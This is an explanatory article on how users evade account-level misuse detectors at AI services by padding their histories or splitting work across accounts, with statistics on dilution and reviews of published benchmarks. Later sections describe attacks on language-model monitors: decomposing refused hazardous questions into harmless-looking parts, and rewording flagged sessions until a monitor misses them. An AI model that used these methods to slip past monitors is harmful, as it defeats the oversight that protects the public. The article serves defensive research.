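# How users can game account-level misuse detectors by padding their history or splitting work across accounts

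## What is an account-level misuse detector?

An account-level misuse detector is a system that analyzes many of an account's requests together to determine whether someone is misusing the account. Banks, review sites, social platforms and AI companies run such systems, usually alongside request-level monitors, which analyze a single request or conversation without the rest of the account's history.

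Account-level detectors examine histories to catch compositional harm, which appears only when someone combines several pieces that each look harmless alone. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site's interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. One click looks the same in both cases, so only the pattern of many clicks can distinguish them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with fraudulent job applications. A person applying under a false identity asks for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do.

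Serious misuse may also take a long time, which gives a detector more evidence. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expects that non-experts who want a model's help to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI came to a similar view about biological weapons and decided to look for patterns of prolonged misuse, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan in a short exchange and carry it out later without the model. An account-level detector would have little evidence in that case, which Anthropic provisionally leaves out of its main analysis.

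### From a request to a ban

A monitor first gives a request or an account a suspicion score, a number that is higher when misuse is more likely. The monitor may be a small classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), a large language model, or a tool that checks for matches against a list of known material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists all of these among the company's tools. The detector then combines the scores over the account's history and compares the result with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

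When a detector flags activity at OpenAI, trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the same user's other accounts. This requires linking, which means inferring that several accounts belong to one person or group. Users can appeal.

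Services can also act on an account's history well before any ban, for example by sending a warning or changing the answers its owner gets. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes how OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI may also hold back a user's answers while it runs extra checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a more recent model, reports that for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests and the monitors look at more context.

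What counts as one account is not always clear, because a developer's single account may carry requests from thousands of customers. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a stable identifier to each customer's requests so that it can block one person instead of the whole organisation. Without these identifiers, a detector has to judge all the customers' requests as one mixed history.

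### Ways of combining the scores

For example, an account might have ten requests, each scored from 0 to 1. Two early requests score 0.7 and 0.6, and the other eight score 0.1 each. The main methods give quite different results for this account.

| Method | What the detector looks at | Result for this account |
|---|---|---|
| Average | All scores, divided by the number of requests | 0.21 |
| Sum | The total of all scores | 2.1 |
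| Highest score | The single most suspicious request | 0.7 |
| Rolling window | The average of the latest five requests | 0.1 |
| Buffer | The two most suspicious requests, judged together | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Checklist | Which parts of a known harmful project the user has obtained | Depends on the content, not on the scores |

The violation rate, the share of a user's requests that a classifier marks as harmful, is similar to the average. Sumers and colleagues describe it as a common way to find harmful users. The sum can make heavy users look harmful, since 100 ordinary requests scored 0.1 each add up to 10, far above the 2.1 of the account in the table. The highest score depends on one request, so a single scoring mistake can flag an innocent account. It can also miss a harmful project split into ordinary-looking requests, because none of them may score high.

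A rolling window limits how much the detector has to process, but it drops older requests, such as the two early ones in the example. Brown and colleagues tested a window of fewer than 100 requests because their classifier could process only a limited amount of text at once.

A buffer detector keeps only the most suspicious requests in a history and evaluates them together. In Brown and colleagues' version, a first model scores every request, and the system saves up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones from a history of 10 to 400 requests. A second model then processes the saved requests, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign. Because the second model processes the text of the requests, it can detect that two of them belong to the same project, which an average of scores cannot show.

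The weak point is the first model, which decides what the second one reads. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter, because that depends on what the user obtains later. A login page is an ordinary thing to ask for until the same user also has the other parts of a scam. Their detector, Magnet, therefore uses a checklist. Experts write down which capabilities each kind of harmful project requires. A language model reads what the AI system produced in each session and marks every capability as present (1) or absent (0). If $v_j$ is the list of marks for session $j$, the account's inventory is

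$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

where $\lor$ means "or": a capability counts as obtained if it turned up in any session. Magnet flags the account once the inventory covers a set fraction of some project's requirements. Repeated and harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory. They also never remove anything from it, so an honest person with a long and varied history could slowly tick many of the boxes. And Magnet can only recognise projects that an expert has already broken down.

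Sumers and colleagues describe a system that writes a short summary of every interaction instead of reducing each request to a number. It then summarises hundreds of those summaries, usually for one user at a time. The resulting report includes a harm rating and cites particular interactions, which a human reviewer can open and check. Anthropic runs this system alongside ordinary classifiers.

### What AI companies have published

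A detector can only analyze stored history. Many business customers had arranged for "zero data retention", under which the AI company keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. In 2026, these arrangements came into conflict with account-level monitoring. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule that took effect in June, under which the company keeps requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. The reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

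OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* followed in August 2026. OpenAI wrote that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction individually, and it previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without letting its staff read them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* addresses the same problem by leaving the data in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic there and send any flags to the customer's own staff. So both companies now say publicly that judging requests one at a time misses some of the worst misuse.

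They are much less open about how well the detectors work. Sumers and colleagues withhold the exact prompt that drives their summariser, to make it harder to attack. They used precision and recall to compare the system's harm ratings with human judgement, but did not publish the results. They did report that human raters found 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough and 98% complete enough. Anthropic edited its 2025 safeguards report to remove information that could help attackers. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report for GPT-6 Astra internal, and its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) also omits details that could help people get around the safeguards.

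The secrecy makes sense, since a user who knew the threshold could try to stay just below it, but it leaves outsiders with little information. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), a comparison of misuse monitors, notes that its researchers had no access to the leading companies' in-house systems and that no public evaluations of them existed. Most of the detailed numbers on padding therefore come from detectors that researchers built themselves.

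### Measuring the errors

Recall is the share of real misuse cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse. All three depend on the threshold the service sets. The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

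Precision is the measure that causes most trouble, because misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 90 of the 100 malicious accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is 9,999 accounts. Precision is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

and reviewers would have to open about 112 flagged accounts for each malicious one they found.

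The detector in this example is informative, because a flag raises the chance that an account is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. But malicious accounts are so rare that nearly all flagged accounts are still innocent. For half of them to be malicious, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one innocent account in 11,000. This is a good reason to put a human review or a mild restriction between a flag and a ban.

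The same arithmetic applies when a research paper reports high precision. Isak and Dressman measured 94.5% precision and 72% recall for a buffer detector on a balanced test set. If half of the test cases were attacks, the false-positive rate was about 4%. On a service where one account in 10,000 is malicious, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.2%.

### Padding and splitting

Researchers mostly assume a user who wants to finish a harmful project without being refused or banned. The user can send any request and see the answer, but cannot see the model's internals, the logs or the monitors. Brown and colleagues also assume the user has a weaker model with no safeguards, which complies with any request but cannot do the hard parts of the project.

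This user can learn from public policies that the service judges whole histories, but has to guess the threshold and their own suspicion score from refusals and warnings. They need to avoid detection only until they complete the task, and Brown and colleagues count a detection as a success only if it comes before then. The service wants to stop misuse while leaving ordinary customers alone, so it cannot flag everyone who looks slightly odd.

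A user can often get past a request-level monitor by breaking a project into small requests. The user can also try to evade an account-level detector by padding or splitting. Padding means adding harmless activity to an account so that its harmful activity stands out less. Splitting means dividing one project among several accounts so that no single account contains enough evidence to be flagged.

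Someone planning a surprise party for a partner who shares their shopping account could use either padding or splitting to keep it secret. An order of candles, balloons and forty paper plates would give the plan away. The planner could pad the order by hiding those items among a large number of groceries and socks, or split it by asking a sister to buy the balloons and a neighbour to buy the plates, each from their own account.

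Padding dilutes, or weakens, the evidence against the account by an amount that depends on how the detector combines its scores. Splitting work across accounts violates an assumption that many detectors share. Brown and colleagues assume that the service can trace all of a user's requests to one stable identifier, and Isak and Dressman assume a single user ID. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that standard monitors do poorly when the evidence is spread over many accounts.

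Many honest people have histories that resemble misuse. Security researchers are the clearest case. To fix a flaw in a program, they often need to check whether an attacker could exploit it, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of this work involves techniques that can also be used offensively. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity as cyber misuse. Similarly, interface testers produce click patterns that resemble those of click farms, and novelists and historians ask about violence.

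When a household or small firm shares an account, a checklist detector adds up what everyone has obtained, as if one person had wanted all of it. Someone who keeps separate accounts for work and home may look like a person splitting a project. Anyone who uses an assistant all day for recipes, emails and spreadsheets produces the same dilution as a user who pads on purpose, so a service cannot treat a large amount of harmless activity as a sign of misuse.

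## How does harmless activity dilute the evidence against an account?

Harmless requests dilute the evidence because their suspicion scores vary. A question about chemistry homework may score a little higher than one about pancakes, although both are harmless. Over a long history, these differences add up to a lot of noise, which can hide a few harmful requests. The effect depends on how the service combines the scores and whether it adjusts its threshold for busy accounts.

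### Sums and averages

Suppose an account has $n$ requests, of which $h$ are harmful. Harmful requests score $\mu$ higher on average than innocent ones. The noise in a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average.

The harmful requests raise the account's total score by $h\mu$. The noise in the total is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ if the requests are independent. It grows more slowly than $n$ because high and low scores partly cancel out. The evidence in the summed score is the ratio of the two:

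$$d = \frac{h\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the service flags an account when its total is at least three standard deviations above the normal total for that number of requests. If the noise follows a bell curve, this rule flags about one innocent account in 740. An account with $d = 3$ has an even chance of being flagged, because its total lands above the threshold as often as below it.

If harmful requests score two standard deviations higher than innocent ones ($\mu = 2\sigma$), then $d$ reaches 3 at $h = 1.5\sqrt{n}$. A user can hide about 15 harmful requests among 100, but only 150 among 10,000. If a user with 15 harmful requests in a history of 100 adds 300 harmless ones, $d$ falls from 3 to 1.5 and the chance of a flag falls from 50% to about 7%. Halving $d$ again would take another 1,200 harmless requests.

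Using the average instead of the sum changes nothing if the service adjusts the threshold for $n$, but a fixed threshold on the average is too lenient for large accounts. At 100 requests, a threshold of $0.3\sigma$ above normal is as strict as $d = 3$. At 10,000 requests, the same threshold lets through 1,500 harmful requests instead of 150. This leniency barely benefits the service, since an innocent account of that size would almost never come near the threshold. The fixed threshold is also too strict for new accounts. At 10 requests, it flags about 17% of innocent users.

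So the amount of misuse a user can hide grows with $\sqrt{n}$ if the service adjusts the threshold for volume, and with $n$ if it does not. This greatly affects how much padding a user needs. The table gives the length of history at which the chance of a flag is 50%.

| Harmful requests | Total requests, adjusted threshold | Total requests, fixed threshold on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 |
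| 30 | 400 | 200 |
| 150 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 40,000 | 2,000 |

A fixed threshold on the raw total has the opposite fault: padding pushes the account towards a flag, but so does any heavy use.

### The highest score

Padding cannot lower an account's highest score. If one harmful request scores above the threshold, later harmless requests, such as requests for recipes, don't change that request's score.

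A detector that flags an account whenever one request scores above a threshold will wrongly flag many innocent heavy users. Suppose each innocent request has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance that an innocent account with $n$ requests never does so is $0.999^n$, so the detector flags 9.5% of innocent accounts with 100 requests and 99.3% of those with 5,000. A service could not act on such flags and would have to raise the threshold for busy accounts. Fewer harmful requests would then score above it, so padding would again help users avoid detection.

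The next table shows roughly how many harmful requests give an account an even chance of being flagged, based on either its highest score or the sum of its scores. Both methods flag one innocent account in 740.

| Detector and strength of harmful requests | 100 requests | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, $\mu = 2\sigma$ | 15 | 150 |
| Highest score, $\mu = 2\sigma$ | 50 | 830 |
| Sum, $\mu = 5\sigma$ | 6 | 60 |
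| Highest score, $\mu = 5\sigma$ | 1 | 2 |

The highest score works far better than the sum when harmful requests are blatant, and padding barely affects it. But it does much worse than the sum when harmful requests look nearly ordinary, as they can when someone breaks a project into small requests.

### Windows and buffers

Harmless requests can push harmful ones out of a rolling window. With a window of 100 requests and the same flag at $d = 3$, a user can keep about 15 harmful requests in the window at any time. Over 10,000 requests this comes to 1,500, the same as with a fixed threshold on the average. The service also tests each account repeatedly, which produces more false flags. Checking only the 100 non-overlapping windows in that history would flag about 13% of innocent accounts at least once, and checking overlapping windows would flag more. If the window covers a fixed number of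 days instead of requests, padding cannot push harmful requests out of it, but they still expire with age.

Padding works less well against buffer detectors, because most harmless requests never enter the buffer. If a user makes 15 harmful requests in a history of 100, a buffer with 30 places would hold about 13 of them, again with $\mu = 2\sigma$. In a history of 10,000, it would hold only about three, because a few hundred harmless requests would score above the average harmful one by chance. The second model would then have to recognise the project from those three requests. Padding therefore still works, but the user needs much more of it. A checklist detector such as Magnet avoids this problem altogether, because its inventory never shrinks.

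### The square root law

The $\sqrt{n}$ in these calculations is well known from research on hidden messages, where a "warden" looks for signs of secret communication. One branch studies steganography, which is hiding data in innocent-looking files. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) considers a criminal who hides data in some of the many photos on a computer. The authorities seize the computer, but their detector makes too many mistakes on single photos, so they have to combine its scores over the whole collection.

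Ker compared three ways of doing this:

- averaging the scores
- counting how many scores are above zero
- a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the scores fit an untouched collection with how well they fit a mixture of clean and altered photos

With all three, the total amount of data the criminal could hide at a fixed risk grew only with the square root of the number of photos, as long as extreme scores were rare. Ker checked the theory on 14,000 real photos, in batches of up to 4,000. Once a batch was large enough for fairly reliable detection, adding a few more photos made false positives fall extremely fast.

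The criminal's best way of spreading the data across photos depended on the detector. If the detector averaged the scores, the spread made no difference because only the total amount of data mattered, just as $d$ depends only on the product $h\mu$. If the detector counted positive scores, the best strategy was to fill a few photos completely, because a very high score counts no more than a slightly positive one. The violation rate has a similar weakness when AI companies use it, because a blatant request counts the same as a borderline one once a classifier has marked both as harmful.

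Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a square root law for radio. A sender transmits a faint signal to a receiver while a warden listens to the same channel through random noise. The sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ uses of the channel while the warden does hardly better than guessing whether there is a signal. If the sender tries to send more, as $n$ grows either the warden detects the signal or the receiver cannot read it reliably.

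The first half of the proof measures how much each use of the channel tells the warden. If the signal has power $P$ and the warden's noise has power $\sigma_w^2$, the information per use is about $P^2 / 4\sigma_w^4$. A signal with half the power therefore gives away only a quarter as much. The information adds up over $n$ uses, and the warden's advantage over guessing, measured as one minus the sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates, is at most

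$$\frac{P}{2\sigma_w^2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

To keep this constant, the sender must reduce $P$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total power over all $n$ uses, $nP$, grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

The second half shows that a very simple detector can enforce the limit. The warden measures the average power on the channel and compares it with a threshold whose margin above the normal noise level shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. An account-level detector needs the same adjustment for volume.

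Bash and colleagues also describe a sender who keeps the signal at a fixed strength and transmits only in randomly chosen time slots. This is the closest match to padding, with the slots in use standing for harmful requests and the silent slots for harmless ones. The sender can use only about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ slots.

*Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) says the radio and steganography results are similar because both rest on the same mathematics of statistical testing. It also notes that the hidden share of the traffic falls towards zero as traffic grows. In the account example, a user could make 15% of requests harmful in a history of 100, but only 1.5% in a history of 10,000 and 0.15% in a history of a million. The user can always hide more harmful requests by adding harmless ones, but each additional harmful request takes more harmless ones to hide than the one before.

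### Detecting rare, weak signals

Adding up all the scores is simple, but it is often not the best way to use them. An alternative is to count only the requests that score more than $3\sigma$ above the innocent average. In the account with 150 harmful requests among 10,000, about 13 innocent requests and 24 harmful ones score that high. The innocent count typically varies by about 3.7, so the harmful requests raise the count by 6.5 standard deviations, compared with 3 for the sum. With this method, about half as many harmful requests would be enough for a flag.

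The service does not know in advance where to put the cut-off. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies a method that tries many cut-offs and keeps the largest excess over what chance would produce. The name and basic idea come from the statistician John Tukey, who told students about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 out of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, even though chance alone would be expected to produce 12.5.

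To use higher criticism on an account, the service first converts each score into a p-value, the probability that an innocent request would score at least as high. It then calculates

$$HC = \max_{0 < \alpha \le \alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(F(\alpha) - \alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

where $F(\alpha)$ is the share of requests with a p-value of at most $\alpha$, and $\alpha_0$ limits the search to the more suspicious requests. In an innocent account about 5% of the p-values are below 0.05, about 1% are below 0.01, and so on. A clear excess at any of these levels is evidence against the account.

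Donoho and Jin worked out when detection is possible at all. They write the number of harmful items as $h = n^{1-\beta}$ and their strength as $\mu = \sigma\sqrt{2r\ln n}$, so a larger $\beta$ means rarer items and a larger $r$ means stronger ones. As $n$ grows, detection becomes reliable if $r$ is greater than

$$\rho(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

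and no method works if $r$ is smaller. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary without knowing $h$ or $\mu$. The sum fails throughout this range, because fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ harmful items have no noticeable effect on it. The highest score does as well as any method only when the harmful items are very rare, fewer than about $n^{1/4}$. In a history of 10,000 requests, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100 and $n^{1/4}$ is 10, so higher criticism would be most useful for a user with a few dozen harmful requests.

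The square root law still holds. If $\mu$ stays the same as the history grows, $r$ shrinks towards zero, and the boundary moves back to about $\sqrt{n}$ harmful requests. A better method lowers the number of harmful requests a user can hide, but that number still grows with $\sqrt{n}$. To detect far fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ requests in a long history, the service needs a monitor that separates harmful requests from innocent ones more clearly.

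One of Donoho and Jin's simulations has a million scores, of which 1,000 are shifted upwards by $2.04\sigma$. Summing the scores gives $d = 2.04$, which is below the flagging threshold of 3. The best cut-off for detecting the shifted scores is $4.08\sigma$, twice the size of the shift. About 23 normal scores exceed it by chance and about 21 shifted ones do, an excess of roughly 4.4 standard deviations. A shifted score rarely gets that high, but it does so far more often than a normal one. Because the method tries so many cut-offs, chance alone tends to produce a maximum excess of about 2.3 standard deviations in a history of this length.

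A million requests is far more than most people will ever send. Donoho and Jin warn that the $n$ required can be enormous close to the boundary, and they leave open how well the theory describes small samples. For an account with a few hundred requests, the theory is mainly a reason to give high scores extra weight.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far treat requests as independent, but people ask several questions about the same thing. Suppose 100 requests come from 10 conversations of 10 requests each, and all the requests in a conversation share the same noise. The history then contains only 10 independent pieces of evidence. A service that ignores this and flags at $d = 3$ would flag about 17% of innocent accounts instead of 0.1%. If it raises the threshold to compensate, a user can hide about 47 harmful requests instead of 15.

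However, the growth with $\sqrt{n}$ can still hold under this kind of dependence. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, extends the law to data in which each item depends on the one before.

Dilution is a more serious problem if the service does not know exactly what normal behaviour looks like. Ker found that the photo detector had a small average error even on clean photos. The error was only 0.00018 of a photo's capacity on the main set, but 0.005 or more on some other kinds of photo. An error this small hardly matters for one photo, but in a large collection it looks exactly like a little hidden data in every photo, and it caused a very large number of false positives in the combined detectors.

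Innocent users of an AI service differ from one another in the same way, since a toxicologist's ordinary requests will score higher than a pastry chef's. Suppose that innocent users' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$. The noise in the total is then $\sqrt{n\sigma^2 + n^2\tau^2}$ instead of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and the number of harmful requests that a user can hide becomes

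$$h = \frac{3}{\mu}\sqrt{n\sigma^2 + n^2\tau^2}$$

Even a small $\tau$ matters in a long history. If $\tau = 0.05\sigma$ and $\mu = 2\sigma$, a user can hide about 17 harmful requests among 100, which is only slightly more than before. Among 10,000 requests, the user can hide about 765 instead of 150. If the service keeps the old threshold, it flags about 28% of innocent accounts with 10,000 requests. In very long histories the second term dominates, and the hideable amount grows roughly in proportion to $n$ again, even though the service has adjusted for volume. Collecting more requests from the same account cannot fix this, because the service still cannot tell whether a high average comes from misuse or from an unusual job.

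The steganography literature offers partial answers. Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) finds a parallel to the square root law for one formal version of the problem, where the detector has imperfect knowledge of normal data. Ker and Pevný (2012), in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, compare users with each other instead of with a fixed idea of normal. They used real images from up to 4,000 users of a social network, with up to 200 images per user. Their method looks for users who stand out from the users most similar to them, and could find one guilty user among thousands if that user hid a moderate amount of data. An AI company could similarly compare a toxicologist with other toxicologists, although the comparison would be less useful if many of them were also misusing the service.

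Higher criticism depends even more on knowing what is normal, because the p-values describe the rarest innocent scores, where the service has the least data. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, show that the method remains optimal for a much wider range of distributions than the bell curve, subject to some technical conditions, but the service still has to know the distribution. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) mentions tests that require only that the distribution of innocent scores be symmetric. These tests are poorly suited to suspicion scores, because most of those scores would be close to zero.

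Extreme scores can also weaken the sum and the average. Ker's photo detector occasionally gave values so extreme that the usual $\sqrt{n}$ rule for noise did not apply. The fitted distribution implies that, against a detector that uses the average, the amount a user can hide grows as about $n^{0.62}$ instead of $n^{0.5}$. A suspicion score between 0 and 1 cannot cause this, but a score without an upper limit might.

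Finally, the formula for $d$ assumes that all harmful requests raise the score by the same amount on average. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studies a sender who can test each photo on a detector and hide more data in the photos that barely change its score. When the sender and warden used the same detector, the amount of data the sender could hide grew with about $n^{0.8}$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 times as many photos, the sender could hide about 40 times as much data, compared with 10 times under the square root law. The equivalent in an account is a user who knows which harmful requests the monitor scores as ordinary. Those requests add almost nothing to $d$, so they need little padding.

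The advantage usually shrank when the warden used a different detector from the sender's, even a worse one. In one pairing, a sender who relied on an older, weaker detector was back at $\sqrt{n}$, and did worse than that with a more aggressive way of choosing photos. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise the warden to keep the detector secret and different from the sender's. This supports the AI companies' decision not to publish the details of their monitors, although some of the sender's advantage often remained when the two sides had merely trained different neural networks.

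## What happened when padding was tested on monitors of language models?

The calculations so far assume a known gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests, so real monitors may do better or worse. Published tests of padding seem to disagree. Brown and colleagues found that padding defeated one detector and left another raising mostly false flags, while Isak and Dressman found that extra harmless sessions made little difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how closely the harmless requests resembled the harmful ones and how many the researchers added.

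### Padding on the same subject

Brown and colleagues published their benchmark in June 2025 and revised it in April 2026. They needed questions that a safety-trained model refuses and a weak model cannot answer. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude models refused to answer, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions.

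A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke each of the 50 questions into harmless-looking parts, sent these to a stronger model and combined the answers. When the researchers asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it refused almost all of them and scored 1.3%. When a fine-tuned small model split up the questions, the score rose to 50.6%, about twice what random guessing would achieve.

In the detection tests, the harmful requests were parts of the dangerous questions and the harmless ones were parts of the original WMDP questions, which leading models answer, so both kinds covered similar science. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, could hardly tell single harmful requests from harmless ones (AUC 0.60). Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the data raised the AUC to 0.76. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.76 means that harmful requests score about one standard deviation higher on average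 than harmless ones ($\mu \approx \sigma$), which is half the gap in most of the earlier examples.

The researchers then simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. Innocent users made only harmless requests. Each request from a harmful user had a fixed chance of being harmful, which the researchers lowered to simulate padding.

The rolling window worked when half of a harmful user's requests were harmful, but failed when users padded their history. Brown and colleagues assumed the window could hold about 30 requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, a window of that size contains a harmful request only about a quarter of the time.

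The buffer detector did better. With the fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at finding a pattern across 30. Both judges date from 2024 and are now far behind the best models, so these AUCs probably understate what a service could achieve today.

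The next table shows the precision for decomposed questions when the researchers set the threshold to reach 90% recall.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The two columns seem to count different things, which may explain why the buffer detector looks far more robust. The first column counts flagged requests, so its precision falls as harmful requests become rarer, even if the classifier is as good as before. The first three rows all imply that the classifier flagged somewhat more than half of the harmless requests, with or without heavy padding. The buffer detector flags users, and padding does not change how many users are harmful.

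The steady precision in the last two rows is also weak evidence. If these histories were 10 to 400 requests long, like the others, most harmful users in the last row never made a harmful request. Even a harmful user with 400 requests would have about a 90% chance of having made no harmful ones. A detector could not find such users, so its precision would match their share of the test.

In this table, 81% to 87% of the buffer detector's flags were wrong. Brown and colleagues list these percentages as false-positive rates, but each is exactly one minus the precision, so they appear to be the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users who were flagged. The researchers conclude that padding can still greatly increase false positives for every classifier they tested.

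### Giving the model the whole history

Newer models can process much more text than Brown and colleagues' judges, so a service could give the judge everything. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepts a million tokens (words or parts of words).

The benchmark has 54 synthetic scenarios in which people use AI agents for jobs such as customer support or software maintenance. In 26 of them, someone spreads an attack over several sessions. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the remaining 14 contain innocent work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. The attack scenarios are 22 to 40 messages long, and about one message in six belongs to the attack. The longest scenario filled less than 15% of the model's context window.

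Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all with the same model as the judge. A request-level monitor judged each session separately, and another detector judged the whole log at once. The third, a buffer detector, had room for 50 messages and kept only those whose meaning was unusually far from examples of what the agent was allowed to do.

Azarafrooz also made a harder version of the attacks. A stronger Claude model reworded each session that the request-level monitor had flagged, making up to six attempts to get it past the monitor. This worked for 90 of 113 sessions.

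| Detector | Attacks found | Attacks found after rewording | False flags, ordinary work | False flags, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Azarafrooz thinks the whole-log detector missed three attacks because of dilution, since the model had plenty of room for the full log. But the benchmark uses only one level of padding and has no unpadded version. The request-level monitor found all 26 attacks but also flagged 12 of the 28 innocent scenarios, so it may simply have been more likely to flag any scenario.

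The reworded attacks give better evidence of dilution. In six scenarios, the monitor still flagged at least one session when it checked sessions separately, but the same model missed the attack when it processed the whole log. After the rewording, most of the surrounding sessions looked like authorised work. But the whole-log detector also caught the attack in five of the 12 scenarios where no single session still looked harmful.

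The buffer detector did best on the reworded attacks. However, no scenario had more than 40 messages, so the buffer's 50 places never filled up. The test therefore shows the benefit of filtering out routine messages, but not how a full buffer performs against padding. Some of the benefit may have come from the judge's instructions, which Azarafrooz adapted to the buffer.

The samples are small. With 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for recall after rewording runs from about 54% to 86% for the buffer detector and from 32% to 68% for the whole-log detector. Azarafrooz advises treating all the numbers as directional.

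### Magnet and harmless sessions

Isak and Dressman published their tests of Magnet, the checklist detector, in August 2026. They built attack data from two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a simple incendiary weapon. Across nine models, the projects succeeded in 18.7% of runs when a single prompt contained all the parts, in 26% when the parts came one by one in a conversation, and in 37.4% when each part went to a separate session.

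The researchers compared Magnet with a request-level monitor that judged each session separately and with a buffer detector, which they call a compression detector. The buffer detector kept the 20 messages closest in meaning to descriptions of known attacks. All three detectors used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

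F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The counts in the last two columns assume that exactly half of the 336 test scenarios were attacks, because the published percentages then correspond to whole numbers of cases. Magnet's precision can also be calculated from its F1 and recall.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | Attacks found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 84.0% | 95.5% | 75.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |
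| Buffer | 81.8% | 94.5% | 72.0% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Each session separately | 61.0% | 96.2% | 44.6% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |

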